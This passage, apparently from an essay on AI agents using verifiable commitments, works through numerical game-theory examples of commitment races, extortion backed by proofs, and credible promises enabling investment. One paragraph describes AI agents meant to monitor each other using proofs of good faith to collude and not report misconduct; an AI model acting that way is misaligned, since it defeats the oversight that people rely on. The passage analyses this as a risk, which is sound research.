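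The tools that help A bind itself may therefore also start a race to set the terms. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) note that the party that sets the terms can take nearly all the gains from a deal. They expect agents to compete for that role, for example by flooding a network to block rivals' commitments.

A simple model shows how a race to commit could leave both sides worse off. Two sides are dividing 100, and each secretly decides whether to bind itself to taking at least 70. Any commitment is perfectly credible. If neither binds itself, they split evenly. If one does, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both do, there is no deal and both get nothing. Outcomes in which only one side binds itself are stable, but the model doesn't determine which side that would be. If each instead binds itself with probability r, binding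 earns 70(1 − r) on average and staying flexible earns 30r + 50(1 − r). These are equal when r = 0.4. The talks then fail 16% of the time and each side averages 42, compared with 50 if neither could make a credible commitment.

### Threats and promises

Proofs can also make extortion more effective. Suppose A threatens to publish B's trade secrets unless B pays 30. Publication would cost B 80, but it would gain A nothing and could lead to a lawsuit, so B has good reason to think A is bluffing. If B puts the probability that A will follow through at 0.1, B's expected loss from refusing is 8, and B should refuse. If A passes a check that only 5% of bluffers pass, that probability rises to 0.69 and the expected loss to about 55, so B should pay.

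A must also convince B that it won't take the money and publish anyway. A proof can help with that too, so even a provable promise not to harm B can make the extortion work. A's main obstacle is that a threat requires its program to act, and proving that a program will act is harder than proving that it will refuse.

Two parties can also use proofs of good faith against a third party. For example, two bidders in an auction could prove to each other that neither will raise the price. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* raises this concern about AI agents meant to monitor each other. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with more information about each other cooperated more. Such cooperation would be collusion between agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct.

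But credible promises can enable deals that would otherwise never happen. Suppose B can put 30 into a venture that A will control and that will return 100. A promises to pay B half. If B's credence in the promise is 0.1, it expects only 5 back, so it doesn't invest and neither side gains anything. If A passes the same 5% check, B expects about 34 and should invest. If the promise is real, A ends up with 50 and B with a profit of 20. B needs a credence of at least 0.6 here, so the check has to be stricter than for a refusal, letting through no more than about one feigner in 14.

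A wants to prove a promise like this, and B wants to see the proof. B might therefore announce that it will check proofs of promises and ignore proofs of refusals and threats. But A can present a refusal as a promise. A could promise that its program will pay B 30 if B signs over the whole 100, and attach a proof that the program will never agree to any other terms. By checking that promise, B would also learn that the program will never accept an even split.
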